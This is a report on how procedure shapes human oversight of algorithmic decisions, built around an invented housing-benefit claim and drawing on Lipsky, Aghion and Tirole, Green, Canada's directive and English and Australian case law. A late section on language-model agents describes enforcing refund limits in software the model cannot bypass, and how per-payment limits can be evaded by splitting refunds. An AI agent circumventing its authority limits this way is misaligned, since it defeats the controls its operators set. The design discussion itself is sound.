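# Rules for using and overriding algorithms: how procedure limits human decision-makers

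## Scores, thresholds, defaults, sign-offs and overrides

Public agencies, courts, insurers, banks and employers use algorithms to sort cases. A program estimates how likely a borrower is to default, a defendant to miss a court date or a benefit claim to contain false information, and an employee then decides what to do. How much the employee decides depends partly on the algorithm and partly on the organisation's procedure: the score at which a case is treated differently, what happens when nobody acts, who must approve a decision, and how hard it is for the employee to disagree with the algorithm.

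In this report, the *tool* is the algorithm, whether a simple points table or a large machine-learning model. The *reviewer* is the person who sees the tool's output and has some power to accept or change it. The other terms are easiest to learn by following a single case.

### One claim, from score to decision

Irene, an invented claimant, applies to her city for housing benefit. The city's tool compares her application with past ones and produces a score of 78 out of 100, mainly because she has changed address twice in a year and opened a new bank account. The glossary in Amnesty International's *Social Protection in the Digital Age* (2024) defines this kind of risk scoring as fully or partly automated data processing that identifies the risk of some outcome.

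The city decides what action follows from a score by setting a *threshold*, the score at which the procedure treats a case differently, which here is 70. Claims below 70 go straight to payment, and claims at 70 or above, such as one that scores 78, go to a fraud team with a recommendation to suspend.

Turning a score into a recommendation is a policy choice, and the same scores can support very different recommendations. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, illustrates this with bail in Kentucky, where court staff added up points for a defendant's criminal history and circumstances, to a maximum of 24. From June 2011, a state law recommended release without money bail for anyone below 14 points. That covered 90% of cases, whereas judges had previously granted such release in 32%. A cut-off of 4 points would have matched the judges' existing practice.

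Irene's file reaches Paul, a reviewer on the fraud team. The city's *default action*, what happens to a case if no one intervenes, is suspension after ten working days. Paul opens the file on the sixth day and finds a letter from the fire service. A fire made Irene's old building uninhabitable, so she moved to temporary housing and then to her present flat. He concludes that the flag is a mistake.

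Releasing the money would be an *override*, a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation or from the default action. Paul would have to pick a reason from a list, write a paragraph and get his team leader's *sign-off*, an approval that the procedure requires before a decision takes effect. Suspending the claim requires none of this. If he lets the ten days run out, Irene will lose the money without anyone having decided that she should. If another city bought the same tool and kept the threshold at 70, but paid every claim unless a reviewer confirmed the suspicion in time, Paul's inaction would help Irene.

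Three measures describe how a whole office handles such cases. Suppose the tool makes 1,000 recommendations in a month, 100 of them wrong. Reviewers change 60, of which 40 were wrong and 20 were right. The *override rate*, the share of all recommendations that reviewers change, is 6%. The *catch rate*, the share of wrong recommendations that they change, is 40%. The 20 changes to correct recommendations are *false overrides*. A second office could have the same 6% override rate with 10 errors caught and 50 false overrides, so the override rate alone is a poor measure of the quality of review. Nobody has a list of the tool's mistakes in live cases, so an auditor may place a *seeded error*, a known wrong output, among real cases to see whether reviewers catch it.

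### Discretion

Paul can release the money, suspend it or ask Irene for more documents. The range of choices that the rules leave to the person deciding a case is called *discretion*. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Lipsky (1980) argued that the discretionary decisions of police officers, teachers, judges and welfare workers add up to the policy that citizens experience, whatever the legislature wrote.

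More rules do not necessarily mean less discretion. In Lipsky's account, welfare regulations were so long and changed so often that staff could consistently enforce only the most basic ones, and police officers could not arrest people for every infraction they saw. Some situations are too complicated for a set procedure. Others call for a response to the person involved, because the public wants its agencies to be impartial but also compassionate in special circumstances. Lipsky adds that discretion supports workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that their well-being depends on the worker, which is a reason for discretion that has little to do with the quality of decisions.

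Irene's claim shows how the two demands conflict. If the city treats everyone with two recent moves alike, she loses her benefit because of a fire. If reviewers respond to each story, she keeps it, but the next claimant's benefit depends on whether another official finds that claimant's story convincing.

Discretion does not always help the person who needs it. In December 1968 the Boston Housing Authority tried to integrate its housing projects racially by adopting a rule that applicants would receive offers only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Lipsky describes how overworked staff got round the rule. They told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, processed the others routinely, and found some lost files but not others. They favoured their traditional clients, elderly poor whites in the better projects.

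Agencies adopt algorithms partly to restrain human decision-makers. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, interprets human oversight as an attempted compromise in which the algorithm is meant to provide accuracy and consistency, and a person is meant to provide judgment about the individual case. Algorithms also shift some discretion from front-line staff to the people who design the system.

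Discretion in this sense is narrower than personal autonomy, a person's ability to direct their own life. Paul's discretion belongs to his post. He exercises it over someone else's income, and the city may reduce that discretion without wronging him, much as a bank may limit the loans a clerk can approve. Irene's autonomy is most at stake, and a procedure can give reviewers wide discretion while leaving claimants with no say. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticises research on human oversight for usually focusing on the professional who operates the system and leaving out the person affected by the decision.

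### Formal and real authority

The city's rules state that Paul decides, but he may not have effective control over the decision. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) define *formal authority* as the right to decide and *real authority* as effective control over decisions. They use information to explain how a person can have one without the other.

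In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal, such as a chief executive, has the right to choose a project, and an agent, such as a division manager, proposes one. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. Each can raise their own probability by working harder, but each further increase takes more effort. An informed principal picks the project she likes best. If she is uninformed and the agent is informed, she approves the agent's proposal. Aghion and Tirole call this a rubber stamp, but it is sensible given what she knows, because choosing blindly might leave her with a much worse project. The agent has real authority in these cases, which are a share (1 − E) × e of the total.

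In the model's terms, Paul is the principal and the tool is the agent. If the tool makes a recommendation for every file, but Paul has time to study only one in five and accepts the recommendations on the rest, the tool's output determines 80% of the cases he formally decides. In the model, an overloaded principal approves more proposals unread because it is harder to become informed. Urgency has the same effect.

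The model also implies that a better tool will be checked less. Let B be the value to the principal (the reviewer) of her best choice, α the fraction of B she can expect from the choice of the agent (the tool), and e the share of cases in which the tool makes a recommendation. The marginal gain from checking is then (1 − αe)B. If the tool makes a recommendation in every case (e = 1), this gain is 0.4B when α is 0.6 and 0.1B when α is 0.9. A reviewer can therefore reasonably trust an accurate tool, but the errors it still makes will go uncorrected.

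The analogy is limited because Aghion and Tirole's agent is a person with his own interests, who puts in less effort when the boss interferes more. A tool has no initiative to discourage, and when Paul approves without looking, the preferences of whoever set its threshold prevail. The reviewer is the one who might put in less effort. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, by Athey, Bryan and Gans, models an organisation that can give the decision to either a human or an AI. When the organisation wants the human to work at understanding the case, it becomes more likely to give the human the decision, and it invests less in the AI's reliability. An organisation that wants its reviewers to read files therefore has a reason to let what they find affect the decision.

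Real authority can also shift from the reviewer to the algorithm even when the reviewer is fully attentive. *The Illusion of Opting* cites research in which algorithmic outputs changed how people weighed evidence and how confident they felt, even though they still made the final decision. Reviewers do not always defer, however. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services in the United States and Britain and classed nine of them as combining the tool's output with their own judgment. Fewer ignored the tool, and deference was rare. But the practitioners were describing their own habits, and at two of the four sites the tool was not yet in everyday use.

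### What makes an override realistic

Irene benefits from Paul's power to override only if he can use it. A *realistic override* is one that the reviewer could see the need for, is allowed to make, and can make without serious consequences for themselves. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) contains the closest published account. It requires an effective overseer to have causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. Knowledge corresponds to seeing the need, and permission is part of causal power. The consequences for the overseer are not a separate item on the list, although serious ones will weaken good intentions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) does include them. Overseers should know that they may override, have the relevant information,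 and face no harm to their careers for overriding while working under a target for the number of cases they process.

**Seeing the need to override.** Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that the Dutch tax authorities used to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of inaccuracy. When the model flagged someone as a fraud risk, a civil servant had to review the case by hand but was not told why the score was high, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). Without the reasons for the score, the official had nothing specific to dispute.

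**Being allowed.** Lipsky's example from the hospitals of the US Veterans Administration involves no algorithm, but it isolates the role of permission. Doctors could tell which veterans needed treatment but not a bed, and they were willing to treat them. The rules barred them from treating outpatients, except people awaiting admission. Lipsky infers that the doctors used this exception by listing patients whom they never expected to admit. When the agency allowed outpatient care, the number of patients under the exception at one hospital fell from 122 to 73 within five months, while the new programme took in 148. Software may not allow such a workaround. If Paul's case system has no release function, he cannot act on his correct diagnosis of the error. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work.

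Taking permission away from reviewers may also weaken their grasp of the case. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt they knew less about the situation and were less causally connected to a drone crash than those who had one.

Albright reports that a school therapist could not see how anyone would let a student go once a tool had rated that student high risk. A therapist who has talked to the student may have good reason to think the rating is wrong, and may have every right to act on that judgment. The obstacle is the consequences the therapist would face if that judgment proved mistaken and the tool's warning was on file.

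### The price of an override

A small model can show precisely when overriding a tool is worth the blame and effort to the reviewer. Its numbers are invented for illustration and don't measure anyone's behaviour. Let q be the reviewer's belief, between 0 and 1, that the tool is wrong in this case. Let Bf be the blame for following a wrong output, Bo the blame for a wrong override, and c the effort of overriding, all in the same units.

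If Paul follows the tool, he expects blame of q × Bf. If he overrides, he expects blame of (1 − q) × Bo, since he is at fault only if the tool was right, and he pays c in either case. He overrides when the second total is smaller than the first, which rearranges to:

q > (Bo + c) / (Bf + Bo)

The right-hand side is the bar that his doubt has to clear.

| Blame for following a wrong output (Bf) | Blame for a wrong override (Bo) | Effort (c) | Bar |
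|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 60% |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | about 86% |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 100%: never overrides |
| 10 | 4 | 2 | about 43% |

With equal blame and no effort, Paul overrides whenever he thinks the tool is more likely wrong than right. The form and the sign-off add 2 units of effort, so he must be 60% sure that the tool is wrong. If following the tool also protects him, because he can say that he relied on the city's own system, Bf drops to 4 and he must be about 86% sure. Once c is at least as large as Bf, he never overrides, even when he is certain of the error, because the effort is at least as great as the blame he would avoid. Reducing the blame for honest but wrong overrides, as in the last row, lowers the threshold below 50%.

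None of these bars is necessarily right for Irene. If wrongly stopping a benefit does three times the harm of wrongly paying one, and the city ignores the cost of Paul's time, it should want him to override whenever q is above 25%. A reviewer who finds it prudent for himself to override only above 86% will leave every case between 25% and 86% uncorrected.

The formula also implies that making overrides easier cannot make up for missing information. Suppose Paul knows only that one flag in ten is wrong, and nothing in the file indicates which. Then q is 10% for every claim, and at a bar of 50% he will not override any of them, even if overriding takes a single click.

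Kentucky offers some evidence that blame matters separately from effort. A judge there could depart from the recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to a court officer on the phone, so c was close to zero. Most judges had also been using the risk levels before the 2011 law added recommendations to them, so if a recommendation were only information, little should have changed. Albright compared cases on either side of the 14-point cut-off before and after the law, adjusting for judges who had not previously used the risk levels. The recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off. Albright suggests that judges now faced less blame for a release that ended badly, because the legislature had recommended it (in the terms used above, Bf fell). The study did not measure blame, though, and some judges may have taken the recommendation as what the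 legislature wanted.

Research on medical liability measures blame directly, though only with mock juries. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that jurors were less likely to hold radiologists liable if they had agreed with an AI's reading than if they had disagreed with it, which means Bo was larger than Bf. A study of more than 1,300 participants, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), suggested that radiologists seem more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had detected it. Hypothetical verdicts on doctors are weak evidence of how a welfare office treats its staff, and findings are mixed on whether the public excuses officials who follow an algorithm.

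The radiology work also suggests that extra effort can reduce blame, whereas the model treats the two as independent. In a follow-up covered by Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, an AI flagged a brain scan as abnormal and the radiologist wrongly reported no bleed. Of the mock jurors, 75% found fault with a radiologist who had looked at the scan once, and 53% with one who had looked twice. If a second look at Irene's file cut Bo from 10 to 7 and raised c from 2 to 3, with Bf at 10, Paul would face less blame for a wrong override, but his bar would fall only from 60% to about 59%.

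## Deciding what the tool may decide

Paul has to consider overriding the tool only because the city gave him the decision. The city could have let the tool suspend Irene's benefit by itself, or shown Paul the facts behind the score without a recommendation. An organisation decides how much to leave to the tool before it sets a threshold or designs an override form, and it has roughly four options.

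| The tool | In Irene's city | What staff still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Decides alone | It suspends every claim at 70 or above | Appeals |
| Decides within limits | It pays claims below 70, up to a set monthly sum | Every claim outside the limits |
| Recommends | It proposes suspension, and Paul decides | Every claim, starting from a proposal |
| Only informs | It lists Irene's two moves and her new account | Every claim, including what the facts mean |

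In *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, Putri and Syahrina use a similar typology by Boos, whose four types are preparing, suggesting, offloading and superseding. Under offloading, the algorithm carries out its decision unless a person steps in. Irene's city officially treats its tool as an adviser, but her benefit stops after ten working days of silence, so the arrangement is closer to offloading.

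A tool affects decisions even if it only provides information. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople gave risk more weight relative to other considerations after seeing a risk assessment. A screen that lists Irene's moves but not the fire could influence Paul in the same way.

Some organisations try to make the choice by formula. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) sets out a protocol from the research lab of the bank Santander, though it is not the bank's official policy. Under the protocol, a task stays with people unless automating it is expected to bring a net benefit of at least 15%. The task then gets four scores between 0 and 1, for the expert knowledge the firm would lose, the resilience it would lose, its exposure to regulators and the damage to trust. A score of 0.70 or more on knowledge or resilience also keeps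 the task with people. The same score on regulation lets the AI act under human supervision, while on trust it limits the AI to assisting a person who decides. A task that passes all these tests can still be put under supervision if the weighted average of its four scores is 0.60 or more.

In an example from Rodríguez Arias and colleagues, a British loan-approval job scores about 0.85 on regulatory exposure, so the AI would execute and a person would supervise. An adviser in a bank branch scores about 0.90 on trust and keeps the decision. A job that fails both tests stops at regulation, which comes first, so the person has less to decide than if trust came first. The weights and cut-offs come from discussion inside the lab and were applied to stylised job profiles, so the numbers reflect a bank's priorities more than they measure anything. Still, the formula makes those priorities explicit,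 so people can argue with them more easily than with an unexplained decision to automate.

### Mapping the decision path

One procedure often mixes several of these options, so whoever designs or audits it needs to trace a case from beginning to end. Each point at which the case can change course gets a row, with a note of who sees the tool's output there, who may change it and who wrote the rule. Irene's claim might look like this:

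| Step | Who sees the output | Who may change it | Who wrote the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The population registry sends her addresses | Nobody in the benefits office | The registry, if she complains | The team that built the data link |
| The tool computes a score of 78 | Nobody yet | Nobody | The vendor, and the analysts who chose the inputs |
| The score sends her file to the fraud team | The fraud team | Nobody on the team | The head of benefits, who set the threshold at 70 |
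| Paul reviews the file | Paul and his team leader | Paul, with sign-off | The policy unit |
| Ten working days pass and payment stops | Irene, by letter | An appeals officer | Whoever set the timer in the case software |

The procedure manual probably describes the fourth row at length and the others hardly at all. Yet nobody can correct the score or the routing in Irene's case, and the rule that finally stops her money may exist only as a software setting, which an auditor would miss by interviewing Paul alone.

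The map often has to extend beyond the organisation. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) traces the process for Dutch child benefit, which begins when a birth is registered. The municipality's record goes to the Social Insurance Bank, which prepares an application that the parents only need to check. In 2014 a computer made the decision in 77% of cases. Officials handled the rest, which the system had flagged as possible fraud or which had an international element and lacked information in the database. Notice of the decision then goes to another agency, whose computers start preparing a means-tested supplement. An official two agencies later can therefore receive a wrong entry from the first step as established fact, and may have no power to correct it.

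Dutch income tax works in much the same way. The computer decides about 90% of 11 million returns a year, and fraud-risk rules send the rest to a tax official. Because those rules determine which returns a person reads, a map of who decides should include the people who write them as well as the officials.

A row such as "complex cases go to a member of staff" is too vague to use. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, suggest naming the unresolved question that triggers the hand-off. In their customer-service example, the system passes on a case when it cannot reliably determine whether the customer wants sympathy or a concrete remedy. For Irene, the rule might be to send a claim to Paul when the file gives no reason for a change of address. Paul would then know what to find out, and an auditor could check whether he had found it. The proposal is conceptual, and it works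 only for questions someone has anticipated. Li and Zhao also warn that employees may hide failures if the record can be traced to them, although those failures are the best source of new questions.

### Where discretion goes

A map of this kind usually shows that somebody else now makes the choices front-line staff used to make. Bovens and Zouridis made this argument in 2002 about agencies that make decisions in bulk, such as tax offices and benefit agencies. These agencies were at first *street-level bureaucracies*, in which officials often knew the applicant and decided case by case. They then became *screen-level bureaucracies*, in which officials typed forms into a system and checked the results, and any discretion was in how they read and entered the information. In a *system-level bureaucracy*, the computer decides the ordinary cases, and the people who turn the law into software have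 the discretion, although they never meet an applicant.

If a benefit depends on living alone, a caseworker can ask about a partner who stays at weekends, but a programmer has to fix in advance how many nights count as living together for everyone. Fixing the rule in advance can be an improvement. Zouridis and colleagues recall that Dutch officials once gave women students smaller grants because women were supposed to be able to sew their own clothes. A prejudice written into code would affect every applicant, but an auditor could also find it in one place and remove it. However, the people who now hold discretion work under fewer checks. According to Zouridis and colleagues, the engineers' discretion appears to have grown since 2000, and data analysts who decide what makes a case risky have ample freedom, with regulation only beginning. Agencies have also had the law adapted to suit their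 systems.

Their claim covers large decision-making agencies but not police, schools, social work or courts. Even for the large agencies, the evidence is mixed. They cite Jorna and Wagenaar, who examined two Dutch cases and concluded that operational staff kept their room for interpretation and that the technology concealed it. Other researchers found that inspectors acted strategically to protect their discretion from enforcement software. An auditor who relies on the official process chart may therefore overestimate how much the software decides.

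*Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to predict where the hidden discretion will be. It draws on the sociologist Michel Crozier's study of a French state industrial monopoly whose rules were meant to govern everything. The machines still broke down, and only the maintenance workers could repair them. No rule could prescribe exactly how to do this, so they decided how and when to make repairs, and managers who depended on them had little control.

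By analogy, discretion in an algorithmic system is found where people are uncertain about how the system works or how to act on its output. In Irene's city, the person with discretion might be the analyst who knows why a new bank account adds points, or the clerk who decides whether emergency housing counts as a change of address. Neither has formal authority over her claim. Pääkkönen and colleagues recommend that designers look for these areas of uncertainty and preserve the useful ones, since people working in them can correct errors that a fixed program cannot. Their essay is theoretical and illustrated with published cases. Crozier's example also suggests a danger, because the maintenance workers used their position to their own advantage. The city should at least know if the clerk's reading of "change of address" determines who comes under suspicion.

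Organisations using similar tools can give their staff different amounts of discretion. Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels (2021), in *Algorithmization of Bureaucratic Organizations*, compared the police in Berlin and Amsterdam, both of which used software to predict where crimes were likely. They found an "algorithmic cage" in Berlin, where the system strengthened hierarchical control, and an "algorithmic colleague" in Amsterdam, where officers combined the predictions with their own professional judgment. They attributed the difference to the organisations and their working habits. The comparison cannot isolate one cause, because the cities differ in many ways, including the software, but it suggests that buying a predictive tool does not by itself determine how much discretion officers keep.

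Putri and Syahrina find that, across 21 case studies published between 2020 and 2025, discretion shrank most in the administration of employment services, where decisions were already standardised, and least in policing. However, thirteen of the studies concern welfare or public health, and the finding on policing is based on only one.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Many governments have treated the choice among the four options as a question of safety, and have answered it by insisting on a person. Green argues that this is a mistake. His argument runs as follows:

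1. Governments permit tools in high-stakes decisions on condition that a person oversees them.
2. The condition protects the public only if that person can catch the tool's errors and biases and supply the judgment it lacks.
3. People mostly cannot do this.
4. The condition therefore makes faulty tools look safe, and moves the blame for harm from the leaders who adopted them to the staff who operate them.
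5. An agency should have to show that a tool is suitable, and that people can oversee it, before using it.

The first premise rests on a survey of 41 documents: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court cases about American risk tools. Twenty restrict decisions made *solely* by automated means, as the European Union's data-protection law does. Fourteen stress that staff keep their discretion. The other seven call for human involvement to be *meaningful*. They do not define the word precisely, but they broadly expect the reviewer to be able to disagree, to understand the tool and to weigh all the relevant information.

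The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Green defends separately for each kind of rule. A restriction on solely automated decisions is easy to satisfy by giving a person a nominal role, and most high-stakes public tools have a person making the final decision anyway. Twelve of these laws let people request human intervention after a decision, but by then the harm has happened, and the person harmed has to know about the right and use it.

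In his account, giving people discretion to override the tool works little better, since experiments and court data suggest that they often override the wrong recommendations. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Explanations and training do not guarantee meaningful involvement either. Explanations can increase people's trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, without removing it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983. Organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than people, and then ask people to judge the machine's work, which is harder than the original task.

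Green's example for the fourth premise comes from Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the detective and commanding officer faced discipline. The chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time, but his department had still chosen to use it, and no investigator could have changed that choice.

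Green does not conclude that tools should run unsupervised. He proposes that an agency first justify the tool in writing. Some uses would be banned outright. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is, given the stakes:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy tool** | People decide; the tool helps only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
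| **More trustworthy tool** | The tool decides, wholly or mainly | People decide; the tool helps only if research shows a benefit |

Irene's claim belongs in the right-hand column because somebody has to judge her explanation. If the agency wanted to combine human judgment with the tool, it would run experiments, preferably with laypeople first and then with practitioners. It would adopt the tool only if the combination improved decisions, and it would need a plan to keep monitoring how staff used it.

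The agency would then publish its case and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments have needed the city council's permission for surveillance technology since 2018. He suggests the American notice-and-comment procedure for state and federal agencies, in which an agency publishes a proposed regulation and must respond to public comments.

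### Replies to Green

A reviewer who misses most of a tool's errors may still decide better with the tool than without it, and Green accepts that algorithmic advice can improve the accuracy of human predictions. An agency deciding whether to give its present staff a tool therefore doesn't need perfect oversight. This weakens the argument that the policy fails because people oversee tools badly, but it leaves Green's proposal largely intact, because the experiments he asks for would measure how much the tool improves people's decisions.

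The evidence is also less uniform than the third premise suggests. Green himself reports that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors. He also says that how good human oversight can get is an open empirical question, and he lists promising changes, such as having reviewers record a preliminary decision before they see the tool's. If performance varies with the procedure, the premise should be that people oversee tools badly under the usual procedures, which is a reason to change the time, information and incentives reviewers get before giving up on human oversight. Green answers that better oversight would still lend legitimacy to tools that are unjust even when accurate, and he is right about those tools. If a facial-recognition system gives the police unacceptable powers, having an officer double-check the match does not make them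 acceptable. But this objection does not apply to an accurate test for housing-benefit errors.

There are also reasons other than accuracy to involve a person. Irene may want someone who can hear about the fire, give reasons and answer for the decision. An official who is a mediocre judge of risk scores can still do this, but only if they can act on what she says. This argument therefore supports a realistic power to override the tool and does not justify a nominal one.

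Public approval may also be a weak check, because a council could approve a long technical report with as little scrutiny as Paul gives on a busy day. Green concedes that robust public participation in decisions about algorithms remains an open challenge, and he gives no evidence that councils reject bad tools and accept good ones. Delay also does harm if the tool would have replaced arbitrary human decisions. There is therefore better support for asking agencies to demonstrate effective oversight than for asking the public to certify it. Asking this of agencies is still unusual, since Green found no policy that required them to test people and tool together before launch.

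### Canada's rule: more human involvement for higher stakes

Canada's federal government makes human involvement depend on what a decision could do to the person concerned. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels, before using it on real cases. The April 2023 text attaches these consequences:

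| Level | Likely effects | Who may decide | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system alone | None |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible, short-term | The system alone | None |
| III | High, hard to reverse, ongoing | A human, with set points of intervention on the way | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | Very high, irreversible, perpetual | A human, with set points of intervention on the way | Treasury Board |

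Training requirements also become stricter at higher levels. Level II requires documentation on how the system works, Level III adds courses, and Level IV requires recurring courses and a way for the department to verify that staff completed them.

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* summarizes the changes as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. It mentions no change to the link between impact and human involvement. A November 2024 draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive*, included a duty to document human overrides and use them to identify problems. Such a record would help an auditor, but it would contain only the errors somebody had noticed.

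Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that give an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation, as well as those that make the decision themselves, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A department therefore cannot avoid the directive by having a person make the final decision, as it could under rules that cover only solely automated decisions. The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency, which has its own legislation.

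A suspension that could cost Irene her home would plausibly count as Level III, so a human would have to make the final decision. Paul's present job might satisfy that requirement, even though he has incentives to let most flags stand. The 2023 text requires departments to test data and models for bias and to monitor outcomes, but not to check whether officers catch the system's mistakes. The level also applies to the system as a whole, so a decision that is minor for most applicants may be severe for one of them, and a Level II system does not require a person to look out for that applicant.

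### Authority limits for language-model agents

Letting a tool decide within limits has become more important with language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions such as sending messages or making payments. For example, an online shop might let its agent refund customers up to €100 and have it pass larger requests to an employee.

The shop could write this limit into the agent's instructions and rely on the model to follow it, or put it in separate software that the model cannot bypass. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) calls the second arrangement "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose". The model proposes an action, and executable rules then admit it, refuse it with a reason or narrow it. Suppose a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and the agent proposes a refund of €140. The software looks up the order, its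 price and any earlier refund, and finds that the amount is over the limit. It can refuse the refund and return the reason, or narrow it by cutting the payment to €100. But a customer who is owed €140 would then lose €40 without any employee having considered the case, so the shop would do better to send the whole case to a person.

The shop also has to choose what the limit applies to. If it applies to each payment, the agent can still refund the lamp in two payments of €70. A limit per order prevents this but does not cap the total, since 2,000 mistaken refunds of €50 on separate orders would cost €100,000. The shop therefore also needs a daily limit on total refunds, and someone who is alerted when the agent reaches it.

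Even small refunds need a basis. Handschuh and colleagues hold that rules should accept a model's statement only on evidence that can be checked, such as a quotation that appears word for word in the source, and never on the model's own confidence. In the shop, such a quotation would prove that the customer wrote that the lamp was broken, but not that the lamp was actually broken. They also treat a failed call, a badly formatted reply, an unclear judgment and a missing fact as four different results. If the shop's software treated all four as "no objection", a network failure could trigger a refund.

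The agent has no discretion over the €100, but whoever chose that figure does, as Bovens and Zouridis would predict. The decision map should also have a row for that person.

### When a public body must keep its discretion

A shop may make its refund limit as rigid as its contracts and consumer law allow. A public body with statutory discretion has less freedom, because the legislature gave it that discretion so that it would use judgment. Under the English rule against fettering discretion, the body may adopt a policy but must not apply it so rigidly that it stops considering individual cases.

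The leading case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, which the House of Lords decided in 1970. The government could make grants towards new equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each, and it lost the case. Lord Reid accepted that a department that handles many applications may develop a policy so precise that one could call it a rule, as long as the department is still willing to listen to anyone with "something new to say".

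Irene's threshold of 70 resembles the £25 limit. If the suspension power is discretionary, the city may use the threshold, and the principle does not require an official to read every uncontested file. But someone must be able to read her letter about the fire and release the money because of it. A tool that decided alone, with no way to reach such a person, would be hard to defend. The principle does not apply where legislation fixes the answer, for instance by limiting a programme to people aged 18 or over, because there is then no discretion to fetter. Canada's guide excludes software that applies such an age limit from the directive for a similar reason.

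Listening is of little use if the official does not find out what matters. In *Secretary of State for Education v Tameside* (1976), a minister had ordered a newly elected council to carry out its predecessors' plan for comprehensive schools. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had put the right question to himself and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. A fraud score may help Paul's city decide which files to investigate. But if the legal question is whether Irene still qualifies for benefit, her statistical resemblance to past cases does not answer it, and an official who looks no further risks failing the *Tameside* test. Courts leave the extent of the inquiry largely to the decision-maker and intervene when it was unreasonable, so an authority may rely on a tool that supplies relevant and adequate information.

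In Australia, the Full Federal Court has considered the more basic question of whether an automated output is a decision at all. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax official had entered details into a template that produced a letter. The letter stated a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest, for Mr Pintarich to pay by a certain date. After he paid, the tax office demanded further interest, arguing that nobody had decided to waive it. A majority of the court agreed, holding that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that the official had never gone through that process. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision had to change as agencies automated their work.

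The majority's approach stops a software error from binding the state, but leaves the citizen with the risk of relying on an official letter. It could also make an unfavourable automated output harder to challenge, since some forms of review require a decision. Some Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating the output of an authorised computer program as an official's decision. An agency without such a provision needs to record who decided what, and when. The last step on Irene's map would make this difficult, because the timer stops her money although no one has reached a conclusion about her claim.

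American courts have evaluated the use of risk scores under due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, when sentencing. It required that the scores come with a written list of concerns about the tool, and held that a score may inform a sentence but not determine it. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. In 2010, Indiana's Supreme Court had likewise let trial judges decide how much weight to give such tools.

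Green considers the Wisconsin reasoning circular, because a tool can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and one that may never change a sentence has no purpose. The court's rule can also be read more mildly, as allowing a score to be one factor among several that sometimes tips the balance. But when it does, the defendant would have received a different sentence without it, and it is hard to explain in what sense the score did not determine the result. The warning list does not resolve this either, because it gives the judge reasons to doubt COMPAS in general but no way to tell whether a particular defendant's score is wrong.

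## Setting the threshold and the number of cases people review

Irene's claim reached Paul because it scored 78 and the head of benefits had set the threshold at 70. With a threshold of 80, the city would have paid her without anyone opening the file. Whoever sets the threshold decides how the city balances the risk of paying invalid claims against that of wrongly suspecting claimants, and how long Paul has for each case.

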